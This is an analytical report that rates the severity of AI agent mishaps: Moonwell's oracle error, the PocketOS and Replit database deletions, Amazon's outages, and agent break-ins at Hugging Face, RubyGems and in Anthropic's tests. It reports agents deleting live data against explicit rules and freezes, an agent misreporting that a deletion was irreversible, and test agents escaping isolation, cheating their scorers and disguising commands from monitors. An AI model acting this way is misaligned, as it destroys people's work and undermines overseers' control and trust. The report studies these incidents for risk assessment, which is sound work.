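In February 2026 a change to Moonwell's price oracle valued cbETH, a token backed by ether, at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and the new code probably treated that ratio as a price in dollars. According to ForkLog, trading bots repaid tiny debts and took 1,096 cbETH. Other users borrowed cbETH at the false price with very little collateral. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans not covered by collateral.

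The 1,096 cbETH were worth about $2.4 million at the correct price, but adding that to the bad debt would count some of the money twice. Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH worth $2,200 and borrowed $1,500, and a bot then took the cbETH for about a dollar. If the borrower never repays, she loses $700, because she keeps the $1,500, and Moonwell loses the other $1,500. Together they lose $2,200, which is roughly what the bot gained. Moonwell's $1.78 million in bad debt therefore understates the total loss, because it leaves out the borrowers' share.

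A Moonwell contributor had submitted the change with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) therefore treats the event as an AI incident, but that label overstates the case for blaming the model. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said that experienced developers could have made the same mistake.

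Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million to a different mispriced asset in November 2025. Protos counts three oracle malfunctions in six months and more than $7 million of bad debt. With that record, Moonwell might well have shipped the error without Claude, so the model should be held responsible only for the risk it added. Manifold's agent market would exclude the loss from this error whatever its size, because a person proposed the code.

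### Step Finance was not an agent mishap

Step Finance, a service for managing investments on Solana, lost about $40 million on 31 January 2026. It later shut down after failing to raise money or find a buyer (Invezz, 2026). If an agent had caused the loss, it would be by far the largest agent-caused financial mishap on record, 90 times Lobstar Wilde's paper loss and 1.4 orders of magnitude below $1 billion.

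OpenClaw Eco, a website about AI agents, attributes the theft to agents with excessive permissions that automated the company's treasury and made unauthorised transfers of more than 261,000 SOL, worth about $40 million. The company instead posted that the theft was "a result of our executive team's devices being compromised". In *Explained* (Behnke, 2026), the security firm Halborn gives the same root cause and adds that the attackers probably obtained private keys, which are enough to empty a wallet without an agent's help.

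The website's numbers don't fit either. Invezz values the 261,854 SOL at $27 million to $30 million and reaches nearly $40 million only by including other assets, which also explains why Halborn's estimate of $30 million is lower than Step Finance's. Thieves probably robbed the cryptocurrency company by a familiar method, and someone later added the agents to the story. Step Finance recovered about $4.7 million, which leaves a net loss of roughly $35 million by its own figures.

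Counting thefts in which the criminals use AI can also inflate the total. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026) attributes more than $1.1 billion of losses in one year to attackers who used AI tools to find weaknesses in blockchain financial services. Including those losses would put the total past the $1 billion line. But the AI did what its user wanted, so these thefts are misuse, not mishaps. The OECD figure also covers many separate attacks and does not show how much the thieves would have stolen without AI.

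### Paper, realised and net losses

The table gives the figures for each case. Where a source doesn't report a recovery, the net loss assumes that there was none.

| Case | What went wrong | Paper loss | Realised loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs, 2025 | agent's own error | $31 | $31 | less, since the eggs arrived |
| Newsroom vending machine, 2025 | customers persuaded the agent | over $1,000 | over $1,000 | over $1,000 |
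| Accounting agent, reported 2026 | agent's own error | about $50,000 | about $50,000, plus disruption | the same |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | agent's own error | $442,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| AIXBT, 2025 | theft through the control panel | $106,000 | about $106,000 | about $106,000 |
| Grok and Bankr, 2026 | theft by manipulating the agent | $150,000–200,000 | unknown | $30,000–40,000 at quoted prices |
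| METR's credits, disclosed 2026 | theft through an exposed agent | $600,000 | none for METR | none for METR |
| Moonwell, 2026 | faulty code that a model helped write | $1.78 million | $1.78 million, plus borrowers' losses | the same |
| Step Finance, 2026 | theft with no confirmed agent | about $40 million | unknown | about $35 million at quoted prices |

Somebody could calculate the missing figure for Grok's wallet from the thief's sales, which are on a public blockchain. Probably only the company knows how much the accounting agent's disruption cost, if anyone there has worked it out.

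## How much of a deleted database or an outage is the agent's doing

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent gave the order, but Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, had left an access key with full permissions where the agent could find it, and his hosting company, Railway, carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. The mistake's rating on a severity scale depends partly on how much of the loss we attribute to the agent.

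### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatched credential.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
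3. It looked for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

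Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Some records cover events only up to that point. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" and doesn't mention a recovery.

The data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces Crane's post: "They have recovered the data (thank God!)." Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes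 that the customer is back up "with all their data". Railway had kept disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made them look unavailable.

Railway probably recovered all or nearly all of the data, so the net loss was two days of disruption and some cleaning up, not three months of records. Crane had attacked Railway in public and contacted lawyers, so he had good reason to complain if the recovery was only partial, but he confirmed it. A few entries from just before the deletion could still be missing, because PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports only that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". Railway also has an interest in saying that it recovered "all" of the data.

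### Dividing the blame

At least four things went wrong at PocketOS, and if any one of them had been different, the data loss would have been small or zero. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane kept a very powerful key in a file that the agent could read. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although customers who used its dashboard had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Crane also had no recent backup outside Railway.

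If all four failures were needed for the loss, it would not have happened without any one of them. By that test each failure is fully responsible, and the shares add up to 400%. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this by considering every order in which the failures could occur. In each order, the whole loss is assigned to the failure that completes the set, and the results are averaged. Four failures can occur in 24 orders, and each comes last in six, so each gets a quarter of the loss.

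When n failures were all necessary for an event, each one's share of the blame is 1/n. Counting only the agent's share of the damage widens the gap between the event and the disaster threshold by log10(n) orders of magnitude. For PocketOS, where four failures were necessary, that is log10(4), or 0.6. The gap widens by a full order of magnitude only if the agent's share is 10% or less.

The number of failures is a matter of judgement, though. Someone could count the key's excessive power and its careless storage separately, which would cut the agent's share to a fifth. Crane and Railway disagree about the key's power. Crane writes that every Railway key had full power. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but concedes that Railway's process made it too easy to create a broad one. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface.

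Outside commentators have mostly blamed the setup. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls it an access control failure. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, claims that the model didn't fail. Both companies sell products for controlling access or managing agents, so they have a commercial interest in blaming the setup. Fixing the setup is good engineering advice, because a written rule can't block a command. But the model did fail, because the agent had a written rule against running destructive commands unasked and ran one anyway, even if a better setup would have made the command harmless.

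The agent's "confession" got much of the attention. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. ServiceNow warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened, and an earlier deletion shows how wrong these statements can be. The confession therefore shouldn't count for much in dividing the blame.

### Replit, DataTalks.Club and lost files

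In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent made by Replit, which also hosted his database. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told him that he couldn't roll the database back.

The agent was wrong that the deletion was irreversible. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that covers database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article that credits Replit with the recovery. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although SaaStr says that the deletion came after nine days of building. Someone relying on the agent's account would have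 recorded an irreversible loss of months of work instead of a reversible deletion in a nine-day-old project.

The user's share of the responsibility was larger at DataTalks.Club, a site that teaches data engineering. In early 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used Terraform, a program that builds or destroys servers and databases from a written description. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised him not to put both sites on the same infrastructure, but he thought separate setups weren't worth the trouble.

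According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop then left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Terraform normally lists the changes it plans to make before making them. Grigorev let the agent run both steps without reviewing the plan himself, a decision that readers mocked in an online discussion, dsr12's *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026). The clean-up was meant to remove duplicates but erased the live site. In a post quoted by deepakness in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, Grigorev lists 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards among the losses, along with the automated snapshots.

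Grigorev got the database back within about a day, with help from Amazon's support staff. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he says he now pays 10% more for AWS as a result.

Lost personal files are harder to rate. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, though TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* adds the word "allegedly". The number of files is a poor measure of the loss, because a programming project can contain tens of thousands of library files that its owner can download again in minutes, while a doctoral thesis may be a single file. Crane gives a second-hand account of a Cursor user who lost a dissertation, programs and personal data after asking the agent to find duplicate articles.

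Crane also describes a case from December 2025 in which the user seems to have done everything right. The user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. It deleted files and shut down programs that were running. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

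| Case | What the agent did | What the user had allowed | What the service lacked | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | deleted a live volume with a key it had found | an all-powerful key in a readable file | an undo for deletions by command, and backups on a separate volume | all or nearly all, after about two days |
| Replit and SaaStr | deleted live records, then wrongly ruled out a rollback | access to the app, but no changes during the freeze | a barrier between test and live databases | yes |
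| DataTalks.Club | ran Terraform commands that erased the live site | both Terraform steps, without checking the plan | automated snapshots that outlived the database | yes, within about a day |
| Cursor's Plan Mode | deleted files after an order to stop | nothing | a Plan Mode that worked | unknown |

### Estimating a loss that nobody has published

None of the first three victims has published a loss in dollars, but we can roughly bound a loss by multiplying the number of customers by the disruption's cost to each. For PocketOS, every figure in this calculation is an estimate, because Crane hasn't said how many customers he has.

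A low estimate of the loss is $30,000, or $600 a firm, if 50 rental firms each spent 20 hours of staff time on manual work at $30 an hour. A high estimate is $7 million, or $7,000 a firm, if 1,000 firms with 50 cars each, renting at $70 a day, could not rent out any cars for two days. The real loss must have been well below $7 million, since the firms were still operating.

The loss is therefore between 2.2 and 4.5 orders of magnitude below a $1 billion threshold. Uncertainty about the number of customers accounts for a factor of 20 in that range, and uncertainty about the cost per customer for a factor of about 12. Attributing a quarter of the loss to the agent instead of all of it lowers the estimate by a factor of four, so Crane would narrow the estimate more by publishing his customer count than anyone could by settling the agent's share of the blame.

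The other deletions look smaller. Lemkin's team had put in more than 100 hours, so redoing everything at $200 an hour, which they didn't have to do, would have cost roughly $20,000, a gap of 4.7. Grigorev's courses have taught more than 100,000 people, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. If one in ten had been using the site and lost an hour worth $20, the total would be $200,000, a gap of 3.7, but that is probably far too high. One deletion in Crane's list, of a content management system (the software that holds a website's pages), cost $57,000. These figures make $50,000 a fair guess for the average cost of the 65 deletions in Cyera's count, though a handful of cases can't establish an average.

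### Amazon's lost orders

Amazon's outages of March 2026 involved far more money. The company lost about 120,000 orders on 2 March and about 6.3 million on 5 March, according to figures reported from inside the company. The second outage took down its website and app for nearly six hours after what Amazon called an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

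The larger figure is plausible. GeekWire, citing Capital One, reports that Amazon's logistics arm processes about 17.2 million delivery orders a day, or about 4.3 million in an average six hours. A daytime outage would affect more orders, because fewer people shop at night.

Amazon doesn't publish an average order value. Numerator, a market research company, put the average order during Amazon's July 2025 Prime Day sale at about $53, so $50 is a reasonable round number, though orders on ordinary days may differ. The table shows how much the choice of order value matters.

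| Outage | Orders lost | At $25 an order | At $50 an order | At $100 an order | Gap to $1 billion at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | 120,000 | $3 million | $6 million | $12 million | 2.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | 6.3 million | $158 million | $315 million | $630 million | 0.5 |

The average order would have to be about $159 for the second outage to reach $1 billion.

But a lost order is not a lost sale. Someone who can't check out at two in the afternoon may simply try again at eight. When Amazon's site had trouble for several hours on Prime Day in 2018, the day's sales didn't seem to suffer much, according to Price (2018). This is weak evidence, since shoppers chasing a one-day discount have an unusually good reason to come back. A lost sale isn't a total loss either, because the seller still has the goods. A better estimate is

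loss = orders × order value × share never placed later × profit margin

If 30% of the lost orders were not placed later and the margin was 20% (both are guesses), the loss would be 6% of the order value, or about $19 million for 5 March and $360,000 for 2 March. The gaps to the disaster threshold would then widen to 1.7 and 3.4 orders of magnitude. The $315 million in orders for 5 March would therefore overstate the actual loss, much as the paper loss on a memecoin does.

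The formula leaves out some costs. According to Ordoro (2026), which cites eCommerceBytes, merchants complained that Amazon kept running their ads during the outage, charging them for clicks from people who couldn't buy anything. The formula also counts a sale that went to a rival shop as a pure loss, although the rival gained what Amazon lost.

### Whether AI caused Amazon's outages

An internal review named an AI tool as a contributor to the 2 March outage. The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for a meeting about the recent outages listed "novel GenAI usage" among the contributing factors, without specifying which incidents. The newspaper also said that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the note before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

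Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't date the incident, but it was presumably the 2 March outage.

Amazon also calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, scorns the distinction between writing bad code and passing on bad information. But Amazon has a point, because an engineer who read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake. The wiki was out of date, the tool repeated it, the engineer believed the tool, and Amazon's systems let one error spread too far. Splitting the $6 million in orders equally among those four failures attributes $1.5 million to the tool.

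The total depends much more on whether the 5 March outage is counted. Including it raises the total from $6 million to $321 million. On present evidence it should be left out, because Amazon flatly denies that AI was involved and the only contrary evidence is a briefing note that didn't specify which outages it covered. But Amazon has an obvious interest in the denial, and outsiders can't check it, so a leaked post-mortem could still raise the largest AI-related loss in this part of the record by 1.7 orders of magnitude.

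Even the 2 March outage may not be an agent mishap. The tool gave advice and a person took the damaging action, so the outage would not qualify for Manifold's agent market.

### The Kiro outage

In a December 2025 outage at Amazon, the agent itself took the damaging action. AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard.

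Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Amazon's statement in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. If ten engineers at $150 an hour had worked on the repair for the full 13 hours, it would have cost about $20,000, a gap of 4.7.

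Amazon told reporters that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", as The Decoder reports, because the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. That is true, but it only shows that a person could have made the mistake, not that a person would have made it as often. If p_agent and p_human are the chances that each would delete the environment when given the same job and the same permissions, and the agent is the more likely to do it, the agent's share of the risk is

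1 − p_human / p_agent

If a person doing the same work would delete a live system a tenth as often as the agent, 90% of the risk comes from using the agent, but if people would do it just as often, as Amazon suggests, the agent adds no risk. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published any rates. I would be surprised if many engineers tried to repair a live system by deleting it.

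A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there had been two such outages and that they were "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

### Mishaps that negligence would rule out

Metaculus excludes disasters caused by human negligence whatever their size, so we can ask which of these events it would have excluded even if they had cost billions of dollars.

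| Event | Estimated loss | Would it count if it were large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | under $200,000 | no, because nobody checked the plan |
| Kiro | about $20,000 | no, on Amazon's account of it |
| Amazon, 2 March | up to $6 million in orders | no, because an engineer acted on unchecked advice |
| Amazon, 5 March | up to $315 million in orders | no, because there is no good evidence that AI was involved |
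| PocketOS | $30,000 to $7 million | doubtful |
| Replit and SaaStr | under about $20,000 | probably |
| Cursor's Plan Mode | unknown | probably |

Judges could disagree about whether PocketOS was negligent. PC Gamer reports that Crane told a critic, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." A strict judge could take that as an admission of negligence, as could anyone who agrees with a Mondaq commentary that faults the setup for not requiring a person to approve destructive commands. A more lenient judge would say that Crane had written an explicit rule against such commands and did not know what the key could do.

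Lemkin has the better case, because he had ordered a freeze and the agent ignored it. But Replit hadn't separated test databases from live ones, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". If a judge counts the vendor's design as human negligence, Lemkin's case fails too, and so does the case against the agent in almost every other mishap, because somebody could nearly always have built a better barrier.

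The people who explain a mishap have a stake in who gets the blame. Amazon called both of its AI-related incidents user error, while Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. A billion-dollar deletion would most likely happen at a large company that had given an agent broad permissions, and the agent's vendor would have a strong incentive to blame the customer's negligence. Metaculus's 80% forecast for the lower threshold is therefore a poor guide to the chance that an agent will destroy $1 billion worth of data. Manifold's $1 billion market is more likely to count incidents involving unmonitored AIs, but its exclusion of ordinary software bugs might rule out the Plan Mode case.

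## Break-ins by agents that did little measured damage

Between April and July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. They took little and destroyed almost nothing. Ranked by published losses, these break-ins fall below an emptied memecoin wallet, but a scale that rates what the agent did puts them at or near the top.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

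In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but it did neither. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had shared an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

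The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents:

- ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers
- gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of servers and a foothold in another
- collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging
- downloaded four private code repositories

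The agents went from one server to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also edited a private code repository and proposed the change, but nobody merged it.

Customers lost very little. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to be connected to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the stolen credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not say what the incident cost.

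The attack was also unnecessary. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and they had already found a way to get the right answer by cheating. Their reasoning logs show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for clues about how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

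If 30 to 100 people at Hugging Face each spent 120 hours on the response at $150 an hour, the labour would have cost about $540,000 to $1.8 million, which is 3.3 to 2.7 orders of magnitude below $1 billion. The headcount is a guess, and the forensic specialists would add to the cost. METR gives one figure, about $400,000 of AI usage that OpenAI donated for the investigation, but that is the cost of studying the attack, not of the damage.

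OpenAI had costs too. It rebuilt a cluster, a database and storage of its own, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Those costs could easily exceed Hugging Face's, especially if OpenAI had to repeat months of work.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In each, Anthropic had asked the model to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking game in which the player must retrieve hidden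 data. A misunderstanding with Irregular, which helped run the tests, had left the environment connected to the internet.

SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* adds that six runs gained unauthorised access, four of them to the same organisation. That is about one in every 23,500 runs that Anthropic reviewed.

Unlike the Hugging Face figures, this count has a denominator, so it can be turned into a rate, but only for models that had been told to hack something. The count is also a minimum, because on 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which was either missed in the first review or outside the runs that Anthropic searched.

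The cost is unknown. If each of the three organisations spent 200 hours at $150 an hour checking and cleaning its systems, the total would be $90,000, which would give a gap of 4.0.

### The flood of packages at RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library where programmers publish packages of reusable Ruby code. On 11 May 2026, malicious packages flooded it. Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traced the flood to OpenAI's agents. It also reported that the agents had run their own code on RubyDoc.info, a site that generates documentation for the packages, and had tried to steal users' API keys, which would let a thief publish packages under other people's names.

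Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages, without access to the agents' reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* summarises the evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had opened 49 of the same files as OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but described their tasks as benign.

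RubyGems is more cautious. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that RubyGems' own investigation found no evidence that the attempted thefts succeeded and could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* gives the opposite impression because it attributes the outside researchers' report to RubyGems.

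The number of packages in the flood is uncertain. TechRadar counts more than 2,000. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio* says RubyGems removed more than 500 and the agents published 88 more by 18 June. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* describes tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts. That count may include other people's spam, and Mend sells the tool it credits with spotting the flood.

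RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days, but existing users could apparently keep using the service. Five people working 80 hours each at $150 an hour would have cost $60,000, a gap of 4.2. The agents collected mostly public information from British local councils.

### Which barriers failed

An INES-style rating depends on which layers of protection remained. INES is a nuclear scale and wasn't made for software, so the ratings here are only a loose adaptation.

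| Barrier | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | agents got around it | missing because of a misunderstanding | agents used RubyGems to get online |
| Safeguards on the model | switched off for the test | not applied | unknown |
| Monitoring by the developer | raised alerts, but OpenAI let testing continue | found the breaches up to three months later | no warning to RubyGems, according to the researchers |
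| The victim's defences | failed, then detected the intrusion | unknown | sign-up checks failed, then staff closed sign-ups |
| What limited the damage | no altered models or packages reached users | unknown | a key was exposed only under narrow conditions |

The monitoring row is the most worrying. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the internal package server. It took the server offline, patched what it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

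*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) gives two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The first would be a failure of monitoring. The second would be a failure of safety culture, for which INES raters can add a level.

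The Hugging Face attack rates Level 3, the maximum for an event with no actual consequences. If the remaining protections had failed, agents with that access could have altered models or code that other companies download, and the result might have resembled the CrowdStrike outage. The package server was also a common cause, because it was both the agents' source of software and their route to the internet. One could argue for a higher level because INES treats damage to barriers inside a plant as an actual consequence, but it is hard to say what damage to a computer network would be equivalent to a melted core.

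The RubyGems incident rates about Level 2. The key theft would have worked only if a user with the right software version had logged in within an hour through the right server, although the flaw stayed open for more than two months. Anthropic's breaches are Level 2 or 3, depending on what the three unnamed organisations do.

### Where the rankings reverse

In the Lobstar Wilde case, an agent gave all its memecoins to a stranger, who sold them for $40,000. The transfer rates L4 on the scale for tool-using agents, below L5 (expanded privileges) and L6 (an escalating chain of harmful actions).

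| Event | Published loss | Loss including guessed staff time | Action level | INES-style level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | none | $540,000 to $1.8 million | L6 | 3 |
| Anthropic's three organisations | none | $90,000 | L5 or L6 | 2 or 3 |
| RubyGems | none | $60,000 | L6 | 2 |
| Lobstar Wilde | $40,000 | $40,000 | L4 | 1 at most |

The wallet incident ranks first by published loss but last on every other measure. Much of the difference is due to cleanup costs, which the published losses leave out. The estimates for the deleted databases and Amazon's Kiro outage included staff time, so the estimates for the break-ins should too. American computer-crime law also counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss. With staff time included, all three break-ins cost more than the wallet incident.

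But the hypothetical $30 million transfer to the wrong account is also L4, two levels below the Hugging Face attack, although it would have lost at least 17 times as much money.

The action levels are also hard to assign here, because the scale assumes that one agent produces one episode. The swarm at Hugging Face is L6 as a single episode, but its 700 agents would get very different levels if rated separately. One GPT-5.6 agent only read ten protected rows of a dataset, which would be L0 because the program that assigns the levels ignores read-only actions. Similarly, the RubyGems break-in is L6 only if the same agent uploaded the package and used it to run code on RubyDoc.info, which seems likely.

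### Whether tests are a guide to ordinary use

People who consider these the most serious agent events so far can point to how much control the developers lost. METR found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some worked out how to disguise their commands, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained a disguised command, though always on a small scale. Disguised commands matter for any severity scale because raters depend on the transcripts. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

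The milder reading rests partly on the test conditions, since the models had been told to hack and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their public products. An ordinary user also doesn't set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking puzzles, some of them impossible. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem of the break-in there, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

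The models had been told to hack in July, but nobody had asked the RubyGems agents to break into anything in May. According to OpenAI, agents like these are given tasks such as writing reports and filling in spreadsheets, and they seem to have been fetching public data as part of a training run. OpenAI's report describes a similar case from 8 May, when an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files, and tried and failed to get online by attacking the internal package server. Ordinary users will give agents office tasks with obstacles like this every day.

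Missing safeguards are a better argument. OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. This may well be true, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and METR didn't see the report before publication or check its claims. Safeguards would also have to work extremely well. Even if they made break-ins a thousand times rarer than in Anthropic's tests, 100 million sessions would still produce about four.

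Containment was quick in some respects but not in others. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, and RubyGems closed sign-ups promptly. But OpenAI did not connect its own agents with an attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. On 19 July, agents running a different model used leftovers from the earlier break-in to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server.

The loss at Hugging Face stayed small mostly because the agents were looking for test material and had no use for anything else. An INES rater wouldn't count that as a barrier, because nobody put it there and an agent with another goal might want more. The milder reading is right that a bill of about $1 million is a poor guide to what agents will cost ordinary users, but it gives no reason to rate the attack below the loss of a $40,000 wallet.

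Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. The main legal difference is probably intent. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had meant to access other people's computers, even though he hadn't meant to damage them. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to access Hugging Face's computers. The worm became famous and changed how people think about security, but American government auditors estimated its damage at between $100,000 and $10 million, far below $1 billion.

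### Counting agents, victims and countries

A forecast question could have a separate threshold for breadth, based on how many agents took part in an event, how many organisations they entered or how many countries it reached. The questions compared earlier have thresholds based on deaths and dollars instead. The nearest equivalent to a breadth threshold is the Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale for British cyber events, which combines cost with the share of organisations affected.

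The number of agents is the least useful figure for judging severity. Starting another agent costs very little, so 700 agents may do no more harm than one. The count also depends on who is counting. METR counts about 700 attackers, while OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single instance of the research model. Both counts are defensible, though they differ by 2.8 orders of magnitude.

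Counting the countries affected is not a much better measure of severity, since almost any internet service has users around the world. The RubyGems attack, for example, reached Britain only in that the agents copied public documents from British councils.

Counting victims is more promising. The Hugging Face attack had one victim, or five if we include the four accounts on outside services that OpenAI later reported, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Adding Anthropic's four incidents, RubyGems, RubyDoc.info and the German wiki brings the total to about a dozen. If a forecasting question set its threshold at 100 organisations within 30 days, the Hugging Face attack would have a gap of 2.0 orders of magnitude with one victim, or 1.3 with five.

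Compared with the CrowdStrike outage, the attack looks smaller when measured in machines than in dollars. Microsoft estimated that the outage crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which is 5.3 orders of magnitude more than the 41 servers at Hugging Face. In dollars, the two events differ by only 3.5 to 4.0 orders of magnitude.

Victims can be counted sooner than damage can be estimated, because a company usually knows it has been breached long before it knows what the breach cost. Finding out who did it can take much longer. Outsiders needed four months to link the RubyGems flood to OpenAI, so a forecasting question with a 30-day window would have to stay open for many months after the window ended.

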